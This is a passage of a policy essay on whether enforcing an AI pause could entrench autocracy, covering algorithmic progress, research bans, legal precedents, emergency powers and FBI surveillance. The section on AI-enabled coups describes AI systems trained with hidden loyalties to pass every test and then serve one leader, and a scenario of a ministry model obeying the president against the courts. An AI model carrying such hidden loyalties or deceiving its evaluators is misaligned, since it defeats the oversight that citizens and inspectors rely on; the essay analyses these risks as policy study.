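Catching up with a frozen frontier wouldn't be a disaster in itself, since governments would presumably have frozen it at a level they thought safe. But the project would have no reason to stop there. If the compute needed kept falling threefold each year, then 2.1 years after catching up, the project could build a system that would have required ten times the leaders' old compute.

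All of these rates are shaky. The 2024 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months per halving. The 2025 one depends on very little data at a crucial step. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and modelled each model's score as

C = k ln(F) + b,

where F is the compute that went into training and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. The compute needed for a given score then falls each year by a factor of e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To find k, they had to compare models of different sizes with the same training recipe, and only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta and with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which gives the sixfold fall. Separately, the three families give about four-, five- and twentyfold, and with statistical error the range runs from no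 fall at all to fiftyfold.

### Whether a pause would slow the algorithms down

The historical rates of algorithmic progress come from years in which companies spent more and more on AI. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause if fewer people work on capabilities and those people have less compute for experiments.

There is also evidence that some of the measured progress in algorithms depends on growing compute. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models and surveyed the literature for the rest, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Much of the remainder seems to appear only in large training runs. Replacing the LSTM, an older network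 design, with the transformer cut the compute needed about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one.

If they are right, a freeze on compute would also stop part of what looks like progress in methods, and a small project would gain less from each discovery than is assumed in the table. I would not rely heavily on this, because the largest transformer in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a hidden project with 1,000 good chips would use, and the results for bigger models are extrapolations.

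Limiting researchers' compute would probably slow algorithmic progress less than one might hope. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight H100 chips, half the size of cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips, which is 1/250 of the draft's threshold for monitoring training.

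Barnett's count omits failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, and it treats a minor improvement the same as a major one. The compute behind the more demanding innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might constrain future research more than it would have constrained past research. But scarcity would push researchers towards ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would need legal measures to support them.

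Automation could reverse any slowdown in algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report on treaty verification, describes this progress as largely the result of standard research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. A law that stopped human researchers from doing this work would then do little to slow discovery, unless it also stopped people from using AI to do it.

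Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could rely on compute limits for at least a few years, partly by tightening them as algorithms improve. They may disagree partly because they assume different rates of algorithmic progress. Carlsmith assumes the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, while Barnett cites estimates that efficiency grows threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, a project with 1% of the leaders' compute would catch up in just over a year.

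### What researchers could no longer do

The MIRI draft would restrict four kinds of research: better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute thresholds, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for a specific task, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but that they see no other way to prevent superintelligence. They would also let officials extend the restrictions beyond today's neural networks to other approaches, such as brain-inspired systems, that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

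Officials would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research under government monitoring and review. Nobody could do "prohibited" research, and governments could not assist it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication in their own countries, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A researcher who accidentally discovered a prohibited method could report it through a secure channel so that officials could contain it.

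Each country would need an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may have to be severe. In a footnote, they raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The United States and China could check on each other by interviewing current and former AI researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve, because these suggest that someone has been doing banned research.

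How intrusive it is to monitor AI researchers depends on how many people the authorities watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency could interview 5,000 people every year with little effect on the rest of the country, but keeping track of millions would require something close to general surveillance of technically educated people.

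The small number of top researchers makes enforcement easier. Barnett points out that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Scher and colleagues propose rewards as well as penalties, and cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 paper on progress in language models, notes that monitoring or shaping algorithmic research is not widespread, largely because of political and practical obstacles.

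### Who decides that an algorithm is dangerous

Under the MIRI draft, a Research Controls division with a representative from each member country would interpret the ban, decide which research is controlled or prohibited, and update those categories as the field changed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, under the same thirty-day power that covers the compute thresholds. The United States and China could each veto the division's decisions.

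The draft gives officials far more discretion over research than over compute. An inspector can measure whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but an official has to predict what other people will do with an idea to decide whether it would "materially advance toward" superintelligence. The draft also covers methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the compute needed, but sets no numerical threshold for either. It presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the training limits is trying to build superintelligence.

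More precise wording would only partly help. A hidden project could use a detailed public list of forbidden ideas as a guide to what to try, but if the list were secret, honest researchers couldn't know what to avoid. The same research can also advance both safety and capability. In 2017, an official could have defended either approving or banning reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers interested in alignment helped develop the method, and companies then used it to turn text predictors into popular chatbots.

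Researchers and companies could ask the division to clarify or change a boundary, but only governments could use the treaty's procedure for disputes. A scientist whose government applied the ban unfairly would have to rely on that country's courts, and the draft lets each country decide what its courts could review. For example, if an academic wanted to publish a study of how the interior ministry trained its AI to obey the president, the government could restrict the study for describing training methods, and the study might in fact describe them.

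### Deterring secret research and ruling it out

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing limits on algorithms inside one country. He argues that a ban usually deters most people when the government makes a serious effort to enforce it, and he notes that governments already forbid some kinds of chemical and biological weapons research. He grants that black-market AI work would be more tempting and might be harder to police.

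Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is doing secret algorithmic work would be "much scarier" than compute monitoring, even with AI tools that protect privacy. He applies this to a single country as well as to the world. A data centre needs buildings, power and thousands of specialised chips, but developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips.

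These two views are compatible because deterring illegal research is a different goal from ruling it out. A state can deter most of it with published laws, whistleblowers and an occasional prosecution. To show that no such research exists, the state would have to know what every capable person is working on, including people it has no reason to suspect. A ruler with that knowledge would also know a great deal about his opponents.

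Deterrence may not be enough between rivals. The United States might trust its own police to make American researchers comply, but it would still have to worry about a secret programme run by the Chinese state, and China would have to worry about an American one. Carlsmith compares this to the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge secret programme. He fears that governments unable to check each other's research would keep racing on algorithms in secret, even while they honoured a deal on chips.

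The better the compute limits work, the less certain governments need to be that they have stopped all illegal research. If a secret team can't get enough chips to build anything dangerous, governments can tolerate some illegal research. Each improvement in algorithms reduces how much they can tolerate. People who fear surveillance therefore have a reason to prefer strict limits on large data centres, which affect few owners, over loose limits that require watching many more researchers.

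If AI took over the research, interviewing scientists would no longer reveal most of it. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI even on very small clusters because, as Barnett notes, a model trained on 100,000 chips might run on only a few.

### American precedents for controlling ideas

The strongest US precedent for controlling technical ideas is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about atomic weapons, the production of nuclear fuel and the use of that fuel for power "restricted data" by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Publishing it became legal only once the government decided that doing so was safe.

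The "born secret" doctrine got its main court test in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified files. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing the article could open the way to nuclear annihilation, a greater harm than the damage to free speech from wrongly blocking it. The magazine appealed, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information that September. *The Progressive* then printed the article, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

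If officials can plausibly claim that an AI paper raises the risk of extinction, a judge who weighs the two possible mistakes as Warren did will nearly always side with them. The judge would also have to rely on the government's experts to tell him whether the claim is plausible.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, federal agencies can have the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on a patent application if they think disclosing the invention would harm national security. The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts and can go to prison for revealing the invention. Orders last up to a year, but officials can renew them. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Roughly 6,000 orders were in effect in the early 2020s. Scher and colleagues report hundreds of orders on cryptography over the decades. The act would apply to few AI algorithms unless Congress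 widened it, since a company can keep a training method secret without applying for a patent.

Encryption is the closest precedent in software. Until 1996, American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and publishing the code online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program as a graduate student, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. Courts could not review the decision to list something as a weapon, so in 1995 he challenged the rules themselves under the First Amendment.

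A trial judge held that source code is speech. In 1999, two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, partly because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no adequate review in court. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. In 2003 a judge dismissed what was left of the lawsuit, which ended without a binding answer, as the *Progressive* case had.

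Both cases also show the limits of controlling ideas that people outside government already have. Warren's order kept an article out of one magazine for about six months, and export rules could not stop foreigners from writing their own encryption software. Still, a six-month delay might be valuable to a government trying to keep its lead in AI during a pause.

### Weapons design or ordinary software?

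In most ways, AI research is more like encryption than like bomb design. A wartime government project produced the main secrets of the atomic bomb, so the state already employed most of the people who knew them. Companies and universities developed and published many of the basic methods of modern AI, and people copy them at almost no cost. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train can also make a translation program cheaper to train.

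But anyone can run an encryption program on an ordinary computer, while training the most capable AI still takes large numbers of specialised chips. AI is in this way like a nuclear weapon, which requires material that few people can get. As long as this remains true, a government can control the hardware and let most ideas circulate freely. The case for nuclear-style secrecy gets stronger as the hardware requirement falls, but by then more people will know the ideas the government wants to keep secret.

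A law's effect on free speech depends on whether it restricts experiments or publication. American governments have much more freedom to regulate what a laboratory does than to license what scientists write or teach. A narrower law than the MIRI draft could ban certain experiments in monitored data centres without restricting papers or teaching. It would miss a lot of research, since researchers could have developed about half of Barnett's 36 innovations on eight chips, but it would give officials no power to stop a critic from publishing.

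Scientists sometimes agree to limit their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists working on recombinant DNA drew up voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. Something similar might work for university AI research, but companies run the largest AI experiments and expect to make money from the results.

A ban on publication would add little secrecy at these companies, which already keep many of their best methods to themselves. It would mostly affect universities and independent researchers, who are best placed to check what the companies and the government claim about their models.

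## How a power to stop AI could become lasting rule

An official who can refuse a training run or hold back a paper is a long way from ruling for life. People who fear that a pause would end in lasting autocracy rely, usually without spelling it out, on five claims:

1. Enforcing a pause gives the head of government control over a resource that decides who holds power.
2. The leader can use this control selectively, by exempting state and military projects, licensing allies, or getting into companies' systems.
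3. AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation limits what a ruler can do.
4. Courts, legislators and other overseers fail to stop the abuse.
5. Nobody can reverse the result.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false, so modest differences in confidence multiply. To use invented numbers, someone who gives the claims 90%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 2.7% chance of lasting autocracy by this route. Someone who gives them 90%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 70% gets 32%. Two people can therefore differ by a factor of twelve even if neither finds the other unreasonable about any single claim. Neither figure is the risk that a pause adds, because AI could replace soldiers and overseers could fail even without a pause.

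### Saying no and owning the machines

The power to block AI development doesn't give a regulator any AI of its own. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a medicine out of every pharmacy in the country but has no factory to make it. Carlsmith is relaxed about domestic regulation because the power to forbid AI is separate from having it. He is partly answering the policy analyst Dean Ball, who seems to suggest that restraint must centralise AI development, because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith replies that aircraft and drug makers also need to experiment, and do so in many separate companies. He adds that a national government already has a monopoly on legitimate violence, with or without AI regulation, so a president willing to break the law could send soldiers into a data centre today.

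But a licensing law can weaken this separation. Under the MIRI draft, officials could ask for copies of a model during training, and because a copy works as well as the original, the agency could build up its own collection of working models. An agency can also bargain, for example by processing licences faster for a company that lets a ministry use its best model first. And the chip registers, resident inspectors and remote switches would let a leader take over data centres with an administrative order, which would attract less attention than sending soldiers, some of whom might refuse.

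Carlsmith doubts that the power to permit AI development can be kept separate from possession of the AI when countries regulate each other, because there is no neutral regulator. A country that enforced the limits through military supremacy, for example, would probably want better AI than the countries it restrained. A single national project modelled on the Manhattan Project would also combine the two powers, since the organisation that judges whether the next system is safe would also get to use it. Carlsmith expects that an international authority would need enough power to overcome extreme commercial and geopolitical pressure to continue development, and that this would bring unprecedented risks of abuse.

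The power a leader gains from controlling compute depends on what AI can do. With the systems of 2026, a leader could use that control to cripple an industry and get ahead in hacking and surveillance, but would still need people to serve in the army and collect taxes.

### Favouritism under a safety law

A safety regulator has to treat projects differently, because its job is to tell dangerous ones from safe ones. A leader can therefore disguise favouritism as the agency's ordinary work. Licensing an ally's company brings him money and gratitude, and access to a company's systems may show him what his opponents are asking their AI to do. Exempting the army or the interior ministry gives him AI that he controls directly.

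But a director can't easily do this alone. Engineers and safety testers write the assessments, and if he overrules them he creates documents that a court can demand. Many of them care about their reputations and could find other jobs. A company that loses its licence can compare its file with that of a rival that kept one. This protects fairly well against crude favouritism but less well against delay, since a pending application has no decision to compare. It also depends on people doing the assessments. An agency that used AI to evaluate AI could work faster and with fewer staff, but it would have fewer employees who might object or talk to a journalist.

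### Rulers who need fewer people

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers still got in and, within about three hours, voted to end it. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, describes how AI could remove this kind of obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI workers loyal to him personally. Someone plotting a coup today has to win over or deceive many people, any of whom could expose him or back out at the last moment. Copies of one AI system will tend to respond to an order in the same way, so the plotter mainly needs to control how the system is trained and who may instruct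 it.

The loyalty could also be hidden. The head of an AI project could train its systems to pass every test and then serve him once they are in use. An army might buy robots from his company and wrongly believe that it controlled them. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and engineers would continue the plot without knowing about it.

The remaining mechanism Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than any opponent can. According to the report, chief executives or officials could demand such access "on security or productivity grounds". *The coup that arrived early* applies this to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has given selected organisations a model with hacking abilities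 that it withheld from the public. The essay says the intentions appear genuine, but argues that a small coalition now controls access to capabilities that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar class as useful for a coup. Calling this an early coup goes too far, since the partners are separate organisations and nobody has used the model to seize anything. But the example shows that withholding a model from the public for a sound safety reason can give a few people an advantage over everyone else.

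AI is still far from replacing an army. It would need to operate weapons and vehicles reliably, and somebody would have to build the robots. But a ruler may need only enough machines that obey him to guard a few buildings and watch the human officers, and he could have those years before he could do without human soldiers.

If alignment is so hard that nobody can make capable AI systems do what their developers intend, an autocrat can't count on his systems to obey him either. The danger of autocracy is greatest when AI systems are capable enough to replace people and still obey orders.

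### A halt for everyone, or for everyone except the state

The argument that a pause leads to autocracy contains a tension, because the ruler needs AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and an effective halt would stop AI from getting that good. If governments set the limit below the level at which machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, and it binds the army and the interior ministry as strictly as it binds companies, the ruler can shut down other people's data centres but still has to persuade human beings to obey him. He could misuse existing systems, especially for surveillance, which mostly requires reading a great deal of material. He would be in roughly the position of a well-equipped autocrat today, who can still lose power.

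Suppose a halt stops every company but exempts a military project, which carries on with as much compute as the leading company had. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year, after two years the project can build a system that would have needed nine times as much compute when the halt began. At the newer sixfold estimate, the figure would be 36 times. A single secret project might well find fewer of these efficiency gains than a competitive industry would, though it could hire researchers who lost their jobs in the halt.

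Without a halt, the ministry would probably buy its AI from companies that also sell to newspapers, courts and regional governments. If a halt exempted the ministry, nobody else in the country could get comparable AI.

| Route to a coup | If the halt binds the state | If the halt exempts the state |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to a leader | Harder, as long as AI stays too weak to replace soldiers and officials | Easier, because the state's systems keep improving |
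| Hidden loyalties | Harder, if independent inspectors examine how developers train their systems | Harder in companies, easier in secret state projects |
| Exclusive access | Harder for new systems, unchanged for models that a few people already control | Much easier, because the exemption itself provides exclusive access |

The benefit against hidden loyalties is the least certain. Inspectors who see all of a developer's code and training data have a better chance of finding a planted loyalty than outsiders do now, but they may not know what to look for. An inspector who works for the plotter could also help hide it.

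Defence ministries will ask for exemptions, and they can reasonably argue that a rival's secret programme might be continuing. The MIRI draft applies its training limits to governments too, but its lighter physical checks at military and intelligence sites would make a breach there easier to hide. A national regulator would struggle to enforce the limit on the army if the president commanded the army and appointed the regulator's director. Inspectors from a rival country would have more reason to look hard, so an international agreement could protect citizens better than a national law in this respect. But a Chinese inspector measuring an American training run would care about its size and have little reason to ask whom the finished system obeys.

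### From an emergency law to entrenchment

Suppose a republic limits its president to two terms and has three large AI companies. In the first year of his second term, AI agents that nobody can trace shut down hospitals in two cities. Nine days later, the legislature passes an emergency law. It caps training runs, requires large clusters to use chip licences that expire after 90 days, and lets the president appoint the licensing director. The president can renew the law every year unless the legislature votes to end it. Legislators have their best chance to prevent trouble now, while the president still needs their votes. They could require a fresh vote for every renewal, so that the law would lapse if they did nothing.

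Eight months later, the director secretly exempts the interior ministry so that it can train a larger model, which it does need to defend against further attacks. The ministry lacks engineers, so it asks the companies to lend it theirs and to hand over their best models. Any of the companies could refuse and tell the public. One agrees, and its licences start to arrive early. Judges won't know about the exemption, and so can't review it, unless the law sends every exemption to a court with security-cleared experts. If the country has joined a treaty, a foreign inspector might notice how much electricity the ministry's data centre uses.

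In the second year, the president renews the law. Another company, whose owner funds an opposition newspaper, is waiting for new chip licences. The director keeps asking for more documents without ever refusing the licences, and the company's chips slow down when the 90 days are up. The owner sues. The company survives if the judge extends the licences while the case continues, but if the judge defers to secret test results, its customers leave long before an appeal.

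By the third year, the ministry's model reads tax returns, plans police patrols and drafts criminal charges, and the ministry no longer replaces officials who leave. The model's instructions are to follow any order the president's lawyers consider lawful. The legislature could cut off funding or have outsiders test whether the model obeys illegal orders. Few members try to do either, partly because the system works well and nobody has attacked a hospital since.

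In the fourth year, the president postpones the election, citing evidence of an AI attack on the voting system. The supreme court rules this illegal. In most countries, the outcome would then depend on whom the police commanders, tax officials and generals chose to obey. In this one, AI systems do much of the police and tax work, and they still run on instructions from the president's lawyers. He also uses them to identify which generals are wavering. The army still consists of people and could remove him, and foreign governments could stop selling him chips. If neither acts, he has time to buy robots to replace the soldiers.

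Even without a pause law, a president could do much of this. He could buy AI models, harass a critic's business and invent a reason to delay an election. But he would find it harder to get a model that no one else in the country could match, or to cripple the newspaper's owner without giving an order that a court could suspend.

This story is more likely than a sceptic might infer from the number of people who have to fail, because their failures are linked. The legislature misses its chance more than once, and a judge, two of the companies and the army all fail to stop the president. That would be very unlikely if the failures were independent, but the same secrecy keeps both judges and legislators uninformed, and a company that sees its rival lose its licences learns to keep quiet. Each success also leaves the president with fewer opponents who could stop the next step. Carlsmith makes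 the related point that alignment research can hardly go backwards during a pause, but the distribution of power can easily get worse.

### Whether anyone could undo it

A ruler with AI soldiers no longer has to fear that his troops will refuse to fire. He might also detect a conspiracy when only two people have discussed it. His death might not end the regime, because AI systems could go on protecting an heir he chose or enforcing rules he left behind.

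But a ruler who relies on AI would need a continuing supply of chips, because chips fail and better ones make them obsolete. Since so few companies can make advanced chips, most rulers would depend on foreign suppliers for the hardware that keeps them in power, at least until they had built a large stockpile or their own factories. This weakens the claim that nobody could reverse such a regime, because other countries could act against it without invading, by withholding chips. That would work less well against the leader of the United States or China, who could put heavy pressure on the suppliers.

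Carlsmith mentions a harsher option, in which countries deliberately build their approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that others could destroy them if an agreement broke down. This is meant to deter cheating on a pause, but it would also let foreign governments destroy the data centres of a ruler who refused to leave office. It is doubtful that they would risk a war to free another country's citizens.

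All of these outside checks require independent countries strong enough to use them. A worldwide pause could leave no such countries if enforcing it led to a world government.

### World government and pauses without an end

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that enforcing a stop to AI would push towards lasting rule. More and more countries, companies and other organisations can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI, so a body that wanted to stop them all would need wide powers over all of them. He also expects a pause to last, because authorities that slow big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely. Hanson puts a low probability on AI killing everyone soon and sees great value in a successful AI civilisation, even one without humans. He therefore has less to gain from a pause than most people, and someone can accept his account of enforcement without sharing his conclusion about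 a pause.

Matthew Barnett (2023) gives a more detailed version in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, starting from tax havens. Governments share a strong interest in taxing capital and have repeatedly tried to close the havens, but the havens persist because each one profits from staying out. A country that defected from an AI pause might gain far more. He argues that stopping every country from defecting would probably require a world government, which might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

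Falling costs make the problem worse. Using Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, Matthew Barnett estimates that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The MIRI draft sets its ban at the same number. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, the price would return to its previous level in roughly seven to ten years. Restricting algorithms would require global policing of what people ordinarily consider free speech. Barnett concludes, though he says he is uncertain, that a global police state may be the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades.

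He would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that one was imminent. Nora Belrose draws a firmer conclusion in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She counts permanent global tyranny as an existential risk too, and thinks advocates of a moratorium bear the burden of proof because governments leave most new technologies alone.

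The nuclear precedent is only a partial answer to this, because the materials for a bomb have stayed rare while the means of building AI keep getting cheaper. A better answer is that the objection applies mainly to very long pauses. Carlsmith thinks a coalition could manage a few years with compute limits, which is far short of Matthew Barnett's few decades. The mutual veto in the MIRI draft would also stop either the United States or China from using the Executive Council to rule the world alone, though the two could still use it together to dominate everyone else.

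This answer works only if a pause ends. In 2023, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause, which he defined as legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire. Legislators could pass such a ban openly, or they could keep extending a temporary one. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Regulators could also tighten the rules until nobody could meet them. Building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has stayed essentially flat since 1990.

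He gives two reasons to expect a pause to be extended by default. If companies have to prove that a system is safe, they may not manage it for decades, because a system could hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. And the longer a pause lasts, the more unused computing power and knowledge build up, so officials would hesitate to end it because doing so could cause a sudden jump in capability.

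Some of the bans he cites were brief, and others have lasted. Scientists and governments soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 one on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning and on editing heritable genes look permanent. None of these long bans required a police state, though few people stood to get rich by breaking them, and far more could get rich by breaking a ban on AI.

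A pause can also become permanent without helping anyone stay in power. Germany's elected governments extended the nuclear shutdown, and voters could have replaced them. An AI pause renewed this way might deprive people of a great deal of medicine and wealth. That is a serious objection, but it is separate from the risk of autocracy.

Carlsmith would reduce the risk that a pause is extended endlessly by dropping the demand for proof of safety. He wants officials to weigh the benefits and harms of another year of delay, because very high absolute standards can keep a pause going after it has stopped being worthwhile. This rule is sensible if officials apply it in good faith, but a leader whose own projects are exempt has a reason to overstate the case for delay, since his lead lasts only as long as everyone else has to wait. To justify an extension, he can always find a scientist who honestly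 believes that the next system isn't safe yet.

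## What governments have done with comparable powers

No country has enforced a pause on AI, so there is no record of how often leaders abuse one. But governments have long held powers that resemble parts of a pause regime, such as the power to suspend normal rules in an emergency or to decide who may run a nuclear reactor. They have abused some of these powers far more than others.

### States of emergency

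A state of emergency lets a president or prime minister act temporarily without the usual limits from parliament or the courts. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney described an earlier version of the study in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They used data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions, and found 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. Their estimate at that stage was 59%. When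 an emergency coincided with a significant decline, the democracy went on to collapse 86% of the time.

How much a 75% increase matters depends on the starting risk. If a democracy normally has a 2% chance each year of starting to decline, an emergency would raise that to 3.5%. If the emergency lasted ten years, the chance over that period would be about 30% instead of 18%, so a power that lasts a decade is much more worrying than one that lasts a few months.

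It is hard to tell whether emergency declarations cause democratic decline, because the wars, coup attempts and mass protests that prompt them can also wreck a democracy on their own. Some leaders also declare an emergency because they already want to entrench their power. Turkey's President Erdoğan declared one after a coup attempt in 2016, and his government then jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. He had been concentrating power for years, and might have found another way to carry out much of the purge.

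Comparing emergencies with different causes is one way to separate these explanations. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) did this for 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Democratic institutions got worse after governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, showed no effect after emergencies over terrorist attacks, and mostly improved after those over natural disasters. The paper reports only the disaster results in full. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* similarly found that in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies over domestic, man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not.

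The underlying conflict, or the leader's motive, seems to cause much of the damage, since if the legal powers caused it all, a flood should be about as dangerous to democracy as a riot. Natural disasters may still harm democracy, however. IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from a University of California research institute, describes data on nearly 100 democracies in which repeated disasters led to backsliding, especially where the state responded poorly to public grievances. It attributes this to emergency measures that governments found hard to reverse. The two disaster studies may disagree because Rydén and colleagues included autocracies, which have more room to improve, and mostly measured changes within the same year.

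An AI emergency could resemble either kind. If an AI system escapes from a company's servers and damages a power grid, the country has no domestic enemy, and the politics might be like those of a flood. If officials blame the damage on dissidents or foreign agents, the emergency becomes the kind that tends to go badly.

Leaders can also avoid declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used so many presidential orders and similar devices that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declared emergencies would miss much of this. A pause regime would probably look more like this than like a declared emergency, because an AI licensing office would use ordinary administrative powers every day.

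### Whether Covid-19 powers lapsed

The pandemic is a useful test because most governments faced the same emergency at about the same time, and few had caused it through their own politics. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) covers the responses of 48 jurisdictions, about 70% of which declared a national emergency. Most declarations and a large majority of the special Covid statutes expired automatically. For declarations, the limit ranged from as little as 15 days in Portugal to six months in Finland. People could still challenge health measures in court everywhere except China, Ethiopia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Tunisia.

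Legislatures can renew emergency powers past their expiry date, but many democracies let their Covid powers end. Most of the temporary provisions in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it, and the United States ended its national emergency in April 2023. But in May 2022, as Hungary's Covid emergency was about to end, its government amended the constitution so that it could declare a new emergency over the war in neighbouring Ukraine. It then renewed that emergency for years. *Pandemic and Constitutional Degradation, a 'Long Covid' Effect* (La Placa, 2025) uses "long Covid" to describe the constitutional damage that outlasted the pandemic in some countries.

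According to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely*, research suggests that expiry clauses and independent watchdogs both help stop governments from keeping emergency powers. But a determined government with a large majority can get around expiry clauses, as Hungary's did.

Covid powers were probably easier to give up than AI powers would be. Voters could see when hospitals emptied, and lockdowns reduced tax revenue and made governments less popular, so most leaders were glad to end them. An AI pause would have no visible end point, and most people would barely notice its downsides.

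### The FBI's searches of foreign intelligence data

Inspectors in a pause regime would collect a great deal of information that officials could use for purposes other than enforcing the pause. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a well-documented example of this problem. Since 2008, it has let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Some of these foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies also collect many Americans' messages. FBI staff may search this material for an American's name only if they can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

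FBI staff often ignored or misunderstood that rule. In May 2023, the government released a 2022 opinion by the secret court that oversees the programme, which described more than 278,000 improper searches. Staff had searched for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests after George Floyd's killing in 2020. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, claiming that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search.

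Some of the FBI's worst search habits arose because some of its systems included Section 702 data in ordinary searches unless the user opted out. In 2021 the bureau changed the default, and it soon began requiring a lawyer's approval to search large batches of names. By the government's count, FBI searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. When Congress renewed the programme in April 2024, it banned most searches that look only for evidence of ordinary crime. A proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

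Both sides of the pause debate can use this case. The court discovered the abuse, the bureau changed its software and Congress tightened the law, and there was no sign that a president had used the searches to entrench himself. But the donors couldn't complain because they had no way to know about the searches, and the public found out years later. The fall in the total doesn't show how many of the remaining searches were proper. Much of the improvement came from the FBI's own rules, so a later director could undo some of it.

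### Facial recognition and protest in China

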